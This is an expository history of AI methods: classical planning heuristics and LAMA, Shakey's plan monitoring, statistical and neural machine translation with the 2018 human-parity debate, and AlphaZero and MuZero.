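In the 1990s some researchers went back to searching forwards from the starting position, as chess programs do. Such a search needs an estimate of how far each position is from the goal. Chess programmers wrote their evaluation functions from knowledge of chess, but the programmers of a general planner don't know in advance what problems it will be given, so the program has to work out the estimate from the description of each problem.

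Drew McDermott, who later defended the claim that Deep Blue thinks, found a way to do this, and so did Blai Bonet, Gábor Loerincs and Hector Geffner, working independently of him. The planner solves a simplified problem, called a delete relaxation, in which every delete list is empty, so whatever becomes true stays true. It then counts the actions in the solution. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes this as letting each variable hold several values simultaneously, so a block can be on the table and on another block at once. The solutions can be absurd as plans. In *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), which applies planning to business software, a relaxed plan can archive a customer's quote at the start and then continue processing it.

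For the three blocks, the relaxed problem still requires moving C off A, because A must be clear before it can move. It also requires moving B onto C and A onto B. The estimate is therefore three moves, which is exact in this case. The relaxed problem does not determine the order of the last two moves, because B stays "clear" even with A on top of it. The order comes from the estimates for later positions.

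| Position | Estimated moves left | Actual moves left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| C moved to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C moved onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B moved onto C | 3 | 4 |
| C moved to the table, then A onto B | 2 | 3 |
| C moved to the table, then B onto C | 1 | 1 |

Only three moves are possible at the start, and moving C to the table has the lowest estimate. After that, moving B onto C has a lower estimate than moving A onto B. A planner that always takes the move with the lowest estimate therefore solves the Sussman anomaly without backtracking. The estimate is too low for two of the positions because the relaxation doesn't count the moves needed to rebuild what the planner has to take apart.

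Finding the shortest relaxed plan is hard, so planners approximate it. Bonet and Geffner's planner, HSP, estimated the number of steps each goal needed and added the estimates together, which counts a step twice if two goals depend on it. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a planner, FF, that avoids this by constructing an actual relaxed plan, though not necessarily the shortest one. This takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In 2000 FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner in an international competition.

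### How hard planning is

The success of such programs is surprising because Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and its hardest problems are the PSPACE-complete ones. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

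The result is plausible for two reasons. A problem with 100 true-or-false facts has up to 2^100 states, or about 10^30, and even the shortest plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs has a short description but takes 2^64 − 1 moves, about 18 billion billion. Nobody could write that plan down, but a program could step through it while storing only the current position, so memory is a better measure of the difficulty than time. Simplifying the actions does not help much. Bylander found that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) starts from that finding.

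In practice, the result means that every planner will fail on some problems, including quite small ones. It does not mean that the problems people care about are among them. Any blocks problem, for instance, has an easy solution that may not be the shortest: put every block on the table and build the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Hoffmann and Nebel noted that almost all the standard test domains allowed some similar shortcut. (A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of object and action, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels.)

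Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, proved results about the estimates in 30 such domains, assuming that the planner always finds the shortest relaxed plan. In 24 of the domains, the planner never reaches a position that is solvable under the relaxation but unsolvable in the real problem. In 12 of these 24, it also never has to look more than a fixed number of moves ahead to find a position with a lower estimate, however large the problem, so FF's search takes polynomial time.

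These proofs explain why the planners did well, but they also limit what we can conclude from their scores. Hoffmann and Nebel admitted that they had used eight of the standard domains as examples while designing FF, which biased it towards such problems. The bias may not matter much in logistics, because delivering parcels is a structured problem. But good results on the test domains were not evidence that planners could handle hard problems in general.

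### The competition and LAMA

The International Planning Competition began in 1998. McDermott and a committee of planning researchers wrote the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) for it, so that every program could be given the same problems. In PDDL, the domain defines the kinds of fact and action, with preconditions and effects much as in STRIPS, and a separate problem file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The manual, *PDDL* (1998), says the language should express the "physics" of a domain and not "advice" on how to solve problems in it. Later versions added numbers and actions that take time. In the 2020s, researchers used PDDL problems to test language models.

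The competition tests whether one program can solve problems from many domains without people adapting it to each. Organisers have scored planners on how many problems they solve, how fast, and how good the plans are. In 1998 HSP performed competitively against four other planners. By 2004, 12 of the 13 planners that did not have to guarantee the shortest plan used estimates based on delete relaxation.

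In the 2008 competition, each action had a cost, and planners had 30 minutes per problem to find a plan with the lowest total cost they could. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes LAMA, which won the main category for planners that did not have to guarantee the best plan. LAMA combines an FF-style estimate with a count of landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. If a box has to go from one city to another and only a plane connects them, the box must be at the airport and later in the plane. LAMA extracts landmarks from the description before it starts to search, and prefers positions where more of them have already been reached.

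LAMA also works out a sensible order for achieving landmarks. If achieving one fact would force the planner to undo a second fact that it needs later, LAMA tries to achieve the first before the second. In the Sussman anomaly, putting B on C requires clearing B, which would undo "A on B". LAMA can therefore calculate that "B on C" should come first, which Sussman's program could not work out by trial and error.

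LAMA's search begins greedily, always taking the position that seems closest to the goal, to make sure it finds some plan. It then looks for lower-cost plans by ranking each position by w × h + g, where g is the cost so far, h is the estimated remaining cost and w is a weight. Reducing w tends to make the search slower but the plans less costly. LAMA lowers w in steps and restarts from the beginning each time, because bad early actions can spoil a plan in a way that changing its ending can't fix.

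LAMA won by a wide margin, which surprised its designers. They found that landmarks and repeated searches helped, but that including costs in the estimates hurt performance overall. Except for LAMA, every planner in the competition that tried to account for costs did worse than plain FF, which ignored them.

### Outside the description

LAMA can switch from stacking blocks to delivering parcels without any change to its code, but somebody must first describe the new problem. Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, observed that planning programs had found practical uses only in narrow domains, with fixed goals, where people could supply all the relevant information in advance. *SAP Speaks PDDL* avoided much of this work because SAP already had a suitable model of its business software, made for engineering purposes, but few parts of the world have such a model. A planner also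 cannot detect what its description leaves out, so if nobody has written that a block can slip, searching will not reveal it.

Classical planning also assumes a very orderly world. Course notes from UMBC, a university in Maryland, list the usual assumptions, including that the outcome of each action is certain, the planner knows everything relevant, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. Shakey's world did not reliably meet any of these conditions. According to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, the 1969 version of the robot carried out its plans without checking whether they were working, and almost all plans of any length failed because wheels slipped or measurements were wrong.

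SRI's answer was a second program that monitored the plan. For each stage, it calculated which facts the remaining steps depended on. After every action, it checked these sets of facts, starting from the end of the plan. If the goal already held, it stopped. Otherwise it resumed at the latest point from which the rest of the plan could still succeed, even if that meant skipping or repeating a step. It called for a new plan only if there was no such point. The system could therefore replan, but the monitor made no allowance for sensor errors. Later researchers wrote planners for actions with uncertain outcomes and for worlds that are only partly visible. These planners also needed people to supply the probabilities, and their problems were even harder to solve.

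Vision proved harder than SRI had expected. In 1966 the team decided not to research it extensively, because they thought existing methods were more than adequate for the project. They then had to simplify the surroundings to suit the camera, with plain blocks and wedges in uniform red, grey or white, lighting that nearly eliminated shadows, and floor tiles with no visible markings. Even so, the team concluded that their first step towards a general ability to see was "very small indeed".

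Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) remarked that people commonly think such robot tasks demand little skill or intelligence, although they raise important conceptual problems. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew the contrast more sharply in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over very little time, so people see and move without effort and underestimate how much computation it takes. His explanation is hard to test, but the difficulty was evident at SRI, where a computer in 1971 could plan a route through several rooms in two minutes, but only after someone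 had entered the locations of the doors.

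## 1990 to 2018: translation learned from examples

Like classical planners, early translation programs could use only what people had written out for them, such as rules and dictionary entries. In the late 1980s, a group at IBM began using existing translations to estimate what its program needed. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) returned to Weaver's 1949 idea that translation is a statistical problem. They believed that weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text had held this approach back more than the theoretical objections had.

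Both obstacles had shrunk, because computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950 and Canadian law required parliament to keep its proceedings in English and French. IBM extracted three million pairs of sentences from about 100 million words of English and the matching French. The IBM group aimed only to translate single sentences, and it left human translators the sort of work that requires studying an author's life.

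### The noisy channel

Suppose the program has to translate a French sentence f into English. IBM's method pretends that somebody began with an English sentence e and garbled it into French, much as Weaver had imagined Russian as English in code. The program looks for the English sentence that most probably lies behind the French one. By Bayes' theorem,

P(e | f) = P(f | e) × P(e) / P(f)

Since P(f) is the same for every candidate, the best translation is the e that maximises

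P(f | e) × P(e)

or, in general terms, P(source | target) × P(target). The first factor, the translation model, measures how well the English words account for the French ones. The second, the language model, measures how likely the sentence is as a piece of English. One advantage of this split is that the language model needs only English text, which is much more plentiful than translations.

IBM's language model estimated the probability of each word from the single word before it. Even one word of context can settle some ambiguities, such as whether the French word *avocat* means "lawyer" or "avocado". The numbers in this table are invented.

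| French | English | Probability of *avocat* given the English noun | Probability of the noun after the adjective | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *un bon avocat* | a good lawyer | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.0012 |
| *un bon avocat* | a good avocado | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| *un avocat mûr* | a ripe lawyer | 0.6 | 0.00001 | 0.000006 |
| *un avocat mûr* | a ripe avocado | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.027 |

The translation model alone would choose "avocado" both times, because French has other words for lawyers and hardly any for avocados. The language model changes the choice to "lawyer" after "good" and keeps "avocado" after "ripe". The program gets both phrases right, although its only information about law or fruit is which words tend to appear next to each other. This information doesn't help with *L'avocat est mûr*, "The avocado is ripe", because "ripe" comes after "is" in both versions and so doesn't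 affect the choice of noun.

The translation probabilities were harder to estimate, because nobody had marked which French word went with which English one. The program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then calculated the probability of each way of pairing the words in two matching sentences, used the results to re-estimate the word probabilities, and repeated the process. Word pairs that often appeared together in matching sentences became more probable, and the others became less so. After 40,000 sentence pairs, the program gave *le* a probability of 0.61 as the translation of "the", and it had found that "not" usually produces two French words, *ne* and *pas*.

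The model gave *bravo* a probability of 0.992 as the translation of "hear", and *entendre*, the dictionary translation, only 0.005. In the Canadian parliament, English speakers show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French speakers by shouting "Bravo!", so the estimate was accurate there but would have been badly wrong almost anywhere else.

In a test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the program translated 73 new sentences from the proceedings. Brown and colleagues judged 48% of the translations reasonable, although only 5% matched the official version exactly. Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch.

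### Phrases and the BLEU score

In IBM's program, one English word could produce several French words, but several English words could not jointly produce one. To get *aller* from "to go", the program had to derive *aller* from "go" and treat "to" as producing nothing. Phrase-based systems, which dominated the field from the early 2000s, removed this restriction by storing translations for whole strings of words, so "to go" could match *aller* as a unit. A stored phrase also includes some context and already has its words in the right order, so the system can translate *avocat mûr* directly as "ripe avocado".

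Developers of these systems combined many different scores and adjusted the weight of each automatically. This required a quick measure of quality, and most used BLEU, which IBM researchers had introduced in 2002. BLEU compares a program's output with one or more human translations and counts how many strings of one to four words they share. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn examine a machine-translated sentence from a 2005 evaluation, which had four human translations to compare it with. The output begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and then becomes ungrammatical.

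| Length of string | Strings in the output | Also in a human translation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 words | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 words | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

BLEU multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives about 0.42. If the output is shorter than the human translation closest to it in length, BLEU also multiplies by e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r the number in that translation. This keeps a program from scoring well by translating only the easy parts. Here both have 18 words, counting punctuation, so the score stays at 0.42, which researchers often write as 42. In practice they calculate it over a whole test set.

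BLEU accounts for word order only through the matching strings, so one can cut the sentence wherever a pair of neighbouring words matches none of the human translations and shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. This sentence has at least 40,320 such arrangements, including one that starts "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". BLEU also gives no credit for a good synonym that none of the human translators used.

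These weaknesses showed in the 2005 evaluation, where the Arabic-to-English entry that judges ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. BLEU agreed fairly well with the judges' ratings of accuracy for the six fully automatic entries, all of them phrase-based systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU might be valid only for comparing sufficiently similar systems, which makes it a poor way to compare a machine with a person.

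### How neural translation works

Around 2014, researchers began to replace the separate translation and language models with a single neural network trained on pairs of sentences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that Google built for public use. In this system, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation.

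The program first cuts the text into common fragments, so that "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". This lets it handle words it has rarely or never seen. The encoder then turns each fragment into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects both the fragment and the rest of the sentence. In *L'avocat est mûr*, the vector for *avocat* can depend on *mûr* two words later, so the system has a way to choose "avocado" where IBM's language model had none.

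Before the decoder produces each fragment of the translation, a component called attention determines which parts of the source matter most at that point. It gives each source position t a score s_t and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

p_t = exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions would give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The decoder receives the average of the source vectors with these weights, and uses it, together with what it has already written, to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment. The probability of a whole translation Y of a source sentence X is the product of these:

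P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(y_N | y₁, …, y_(N−1), X)

If "The", "avocado", "is" and "ripe" had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the probability of the sentence would be their product, about 0.62. The most probable first word does not always lead to the most probable sentence, so the program keeps several partial translations and extends the most promising ones. Each extra word multiplies the total by a number below one, which favours short translations. Google therefore adjusted the scores for length and penalised translations that seemed to skip part of the source.

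During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network to make the human translation of each sentence more probable. Google's public test for English to French used 36 million sentence pairs, and its own collections were a hundred to a thousand times larger. Google did not give the system a dictionary, a grammar or any facts.

### What Google measured

Neural translation was a large improvement at the time, though general language models later took over the task. Wu and colleagues asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), using 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites in each of six translation directions. From Chinese to English, Google's phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64. From English to Spanish, the averages were 4.89, 5.43 and 5.50.

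Google described this as a reduction in translation errors of about 60%. The figure corresponds to the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, which for Chinese to English was

(4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694) ≈ 60%

The share, which is not a count of errors, ranged from 58% to 87% across the six translation directions. The Chinese-to-English shortfall from a perfect score of 6 fell by only about a quarter. The test sentences were also fairly simple, and raters did not always fully understand them out of context.

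The same experiments gave a further reason to distrust BLEU. When the team trained its English-to-French system directly to raise its BLEU score, the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

### The Transformer

Google's 2016 system was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one fragment at a time. Each step depends on the one before, so a computer can't work on all the steps at once, and this slows training. In 2017 another group at Google introduced the Transformer, which doesn't use recurrence.

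A Transformer's encoder also applies attention within the source sentence. Each word's vector becomes a weighted combination of information from all the words, however far apart they are, and the network can calculate these combinations for the whole sentence at once. It uses several sets of weights in parallel, so one might connect a verb to its subject and another an adjective to its noun. Weighted averages ignore word order, so the network also adds information about each word's position. The decoder still produces its translation one fragment at a time. The design proved useful far beyond translation, and large language models are built on it.

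### The 2018 claim of human parity

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its Transformer-based system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of machine and human translations. The team's best system combined nine versions, which had learned from at least 18 million sentence pairs.

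The test consisted of 2,001 news sentences from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared task compares systems by human judgment. Fifteen bilingual crowd workers saw Chinese sentences in random order, each with one English translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Three workers judged each sentence. The team added some deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters.

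| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best experimental system | 69.0 |
| Professional translators working from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

Ranking the systems by BLEU would have given a different winner. Measured against WMT's human translation, Google Translate scored 33.56 and Microsoft's best system 28.07, although the raters put Google last.

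Hassan and colleagues cautioned that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text. Their definition still favored the machine, because a test can fail to find a difference that exists. In each of three further samples from the same test set, the professional translation scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than all of Microsoft's systems, but no single sample was large enough for the difference to be significant.

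### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Microsoft released its data, and two groups re-examined the claim within months. One group, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, suspected that the random order of the sentences had hidden the machine's mistakes. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), they recruited professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience and showed them Microsoft's best machine translation beside the professional one, without saying which was which. Some compared how accurately the two conveyed the Chinese, while others saw only the English and chose the better-written version. Each translator assessed both single sentences and complete articles.

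| Question | Unit | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Even professionals found no significant difference in accuracy between human and machine translations of isolated sentences, but when they judged the accuracy of whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. They rated the quality of the English higher in the human translations in both settings, and Microsoft had not asked its raters to judge that quality separately.

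Microsoft's system translated every sentence separately, so it had no means of keeping names consistent. In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In another, the system translated a festival's name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A judge who saw only the second sentence would have little reason to object to the name.

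### Original Chinese and professional judges

The other group, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that journalists had written half of the test sentences in English. WMT had these translated into Chinese for the test, and Microsoft's system then translated them back into English. Translators tend to simplify and to choose conventional wording, which makes their output easier for a machine to translate. In samples of equal length, the sentences first written in Chinese used 13% more distinct words, which partly confirmed this.

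Five bilingual people ranked the professional, Microsoft and Google translations, and a statistical method converted the rankings into scores. On text first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a statistically significant difference. On text first written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

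The most persuasive evidence came from Microsoft's own ratings. When Toral and colleagues analysed only the sentences originally written in Chinese, those ratings also put the professional translation significantly ahead of the machine's. The same crowd workers had rated single sentences in random order, so the choice of source sentences alone was enough to change the result.

The judges' expertise mattered as well. Two of the five were professional translators and three were language-technology researchers. On original Chinese text, the human translation scored 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20 in the professionals' rankings. In the researchers' rankings the scores were 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not significant, even though the researchers could also see the sentences before and after. The professionals agreed with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, where 0 is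 chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are low, and two professionals are a very small sample.

### Which human translator?

The two groups then collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), for which they ordered a second professional translation, edited by a native speaker to make the English more natural. The editing made it read well but removed content. Some of the meaning was missing from 62 of 150 sentences, compared with 22 in the translation Microsoft had commissioned and 34 in the machine's. When judges compared this second version with the machine's, article by article, they no longer found the human one significantly more accurate, though they still much preferred its English. A claim of parity with "human translation" therefore depends partly on which human translation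 is used for comparison.

One bilingual researcher also classified the errors in the same 150 sentences without knowing who or what had produced each version.

| Sentences with at least one error (of 150) | Microsoft's professional translation | Second professional translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
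| Visible only in context | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The judge applied a strict standard, finding fault with more than half of the sentences in the better human translation. Microsoft's own analysts had reported wrong words in under 8% of their system's sentences. The absolute numbers are therefore of little use, but the columns can be compared because the same person judged them all.

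These re-examinations had few judges and covered one kind of text in one language direction. The first was also designed on the assumption that people were still better, with a method chosen to make differences easier to detect. However, results from WMT independently supported their findings. In 2018 an English-to-Czech system scored higher than the human translation under the usual rules. The next year the organisers used only texts originally written in the source language and let judges see the context, and the same system did significantly worse than the human translators. In 2018 machines therefore roughly matched professionals on the accuracy of isolated news sentences but were behind them on complete articles.

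### What remained of Bar-Hillel's objection

A few weeks before Microsoft's announcement, Douglas Hofstadter attacked Google Translate in *The Atlantic*. Hofstadter, who also translates literature, said that he first absorbs the ideas of a text until they evoke many related scenes, and only then looks for words in the other language. Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* quotes him as saying that ideas, not words, are "sloshing back and forth" in his mind. He thought Google's program skipped the first stage entirely.

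One of Hofstadter's tests, quoted in New Savanna's *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018), describes a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so "his car" and "her car" are both *sa voiture*. The most probable word-by-word translation says that the house has *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the contrast between the owners, and Google Translate made this mistake. A French speaker would keep the contrast by adding *à lui* and *à elle*, "belonging to him" and "belonging to her". More context would not have helped the program, since the sentence already contains everything a translator needs.

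Hofstadter also compared Google's version of a passage by the Chinese playwright Yang Jiang with his own. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* remarked that he was criticising the program for not translating as well as he did. That is a high standard, and a few examples chosen by a critic can't show how often a system fails. But the blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), which disputes other parts of his article, accepts that Google Translate usually fell short of good human translators, though it calls the program extremely useful.

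Bar-Hillel's 1960 objection was more specific. He argued that a machine would mistranslate "The box was in the pen" because it did not know the sizes of boxes and pens. Neither Microsoft's team nor its critics tested this sentence, but neural translation did weaken part of his argument. Unlike the word-matching programs he had dismissed, a neural encoder represents word order, so it can learn to translate "pen" differently in "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". But if its training examples rarely mention playpens, it will probably translate "pen" as a writing instrument.

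Some of the errors in 2018 were close to the kind he had in mind. One article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, mentioned her family without any Chinese word for "his" or "her", though English needs one. Microsoft's system wrote "his", while the human translators wrote "her", which they could have learned from the rest of the article or from knowing who she was. But most of the machine's extra errors were more ordinary, such as wrong words, garbled names and bad word order.

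Bar-Hillel was right that a system translating one sentence at a time would sometimes lack the knowledge it needed, but he overestimated how much this would matter. He had expected machines never to come near qualified translators, yet by 2018 professional judges preferred the machine's version of a complete news article 37% of the time. Researchers did this by training larger networks on more examples, without the universal encyclopedia he thought necessary.

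Microsoft's system translated news nearly as well as a professional, but it could only turn Chinese sentences into English ones. This also counts against calling translation "AI-complete", meaning that it requires general intelligence, at least for news. Like earlier translation programs, the system chose no actions, so its success was no evidence that machines were getting better at planning.

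## 2016 to 2026: game players and protein structure predictors

Unlike a translation program, a Go program has to choose actions, and Deep Blue's kind of search had failed at Go for lack of a good evaluation function. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), judged positions with trained neural networks instead of a handwritten formula. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 games to 1. One of its moves in the second game was so far from accepted play that it changed Lee's opinion of the program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, quote him as saying he had thought it "merely a machine" and now considered it creative.

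AlphaGo had learned partly from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and in late 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the resulting program, AlphaZero, the first to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game and a neural network whose settings are random at first. The network takes a position s and produces two outputs:

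(p, v) = f(s)

The policy p gives each move a probability, a first guess about which moves are worth examining. The value v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It serves the same purpose as Shannon's evaluation function, but programmers don't specify how much a queen is worth.

The program then plays against itself, using a search to choose every move. After each game it has three things for every position: the network's outputs, the share of the search that went to each move (π), and the final result (z). It adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce the error

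l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large if the network's prediction of the winner was wrong, and the second is large if its policy differed from the outcome of the search. The third term penalizes extreme settings.

Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimated the value at 0.2. The search then spent 25%, 70% and 5% of its effort on the three moves, and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is about 1.10. Training raises the value estimate and shifts the policy towards the second move. The network learns to guess immediately what the search needed hundreds of steps to find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

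*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that training AlphaZero took about nine hours for chess, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. Shogi took 12 hours and Go 13 days.

### Which move to examine next

AlphaZero's search, called Monte Carlo tree search, does not try every move to a fixed depth. It runs a series of simulations, 800 per move during training. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves the search has already tried until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. At every step along the way, the program picks the move with the highest

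Q + C × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, here on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the move's probability according to the policy, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and ΣN is the sum of N over all moves from that position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives C as about 1.25, rising very slowly as the simulations accumulate.

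Everything after Q is an exploration bonus. It is large when a move has a high policy probability and the search has rarely tried it, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. The table below shows an invented position after 100 simulations.

| Move | Times tried (N) | Average value (Q) | Policy (P) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 25 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
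| C | 5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.77 |

For move C, the bonus is 1.25 × 0.2 × √100 / 6 ≈ 0.42. C has the lowest average value, but the search has tried it only five times, so it gets the next simulation. If the network rates the new position at only 0.17, C's average drops to (5 × 0.35 + 0.17) / 6 = 0.32 and its bonus to 0.36, for a total of 0.68. The search then returns to A, which still has 0.69. Bad moves get a few simulations each, and most simulations go to the promising moves. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

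### The match against Stockfish

In 2018 Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero had played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which searched by alpha-beta pruning as Deep Blue had. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero also won a match in which it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

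An earlier match had been less convincing. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses for AlphaZero, but both programs had one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. The later match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also won the matches DeepMind added against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong book of openings. The programs ran on different kinds of chip, so it is hard to say whether they had equal computing power.

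AlphaZero was a late success for the selective kind of program that Shannon had preferred in 1950. It was only a partial answer to McCarthy's question of how people find good moves while examining so few positions. DeepMind estimated that a grandmaster considers hundreds of positions per decision and AlphaZero tens of thousands.

Learned evaluation turned out to matter more than the choice between the old and new kinds of search. Stockfish's programmers kept the older search, alpha-beta pruning, and added a neural network for evaluating positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 Elo ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The 208-point difference means that Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela, counting draws as half.

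AlphaZero's method was general enough to work for three games with almost no adjustment, but each trained program was still narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi. When DeepMind announced the 2018 results, it acknowledged that systems with very high skill at one task often failed at "even slightly modified tasks".

### MuZero learns the rules

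Like Deep Blue, AlphaZero searched with an exact world model that its programmers had supplied. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, had to learn one.

MuZero has three learned parts. One converts the recent history of the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third produces a policy and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a position. MuZero can therefore search a tree of imagined futures without consulting the real game. During training, it predicts rewards, values and policies for five steps ahead and compares them with what happened in the game and with the results of later searches. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of those three quantities, so it doesn't have to depict the board and can leave out details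 that make no difference to MuZero's choices.

MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, where it beat the best previous program in 42. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. Searching longer improved its play much more in Go than in Atari, where the benefit stopped at around 100 simulations per move. The team suggested that this was because its model of the video games was less accurate.

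People still supplied the goal, either a score or a win. MuZero also had access to the legal moves in the current position, though not in the positions it simulated. Its method did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker. Its main limitation was how much practice it needed. It used 20 billion frames per Atari game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version designed to need less practice used about 39 days' worth and scored about seven times as much as human testers.

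On the scale of the three grades of planning, MuZero went a step beyond search with a supplied model because it learned to predict the consequences of actions. But it could do so only in an environment where a very large number of failures was acceptable.

### Grandmaster chess without search

MuZero also played Atari games well when it followed its policy without searching. Its training seemed to have transferred much of the benefit of searching into the network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this transfer could go in chess.

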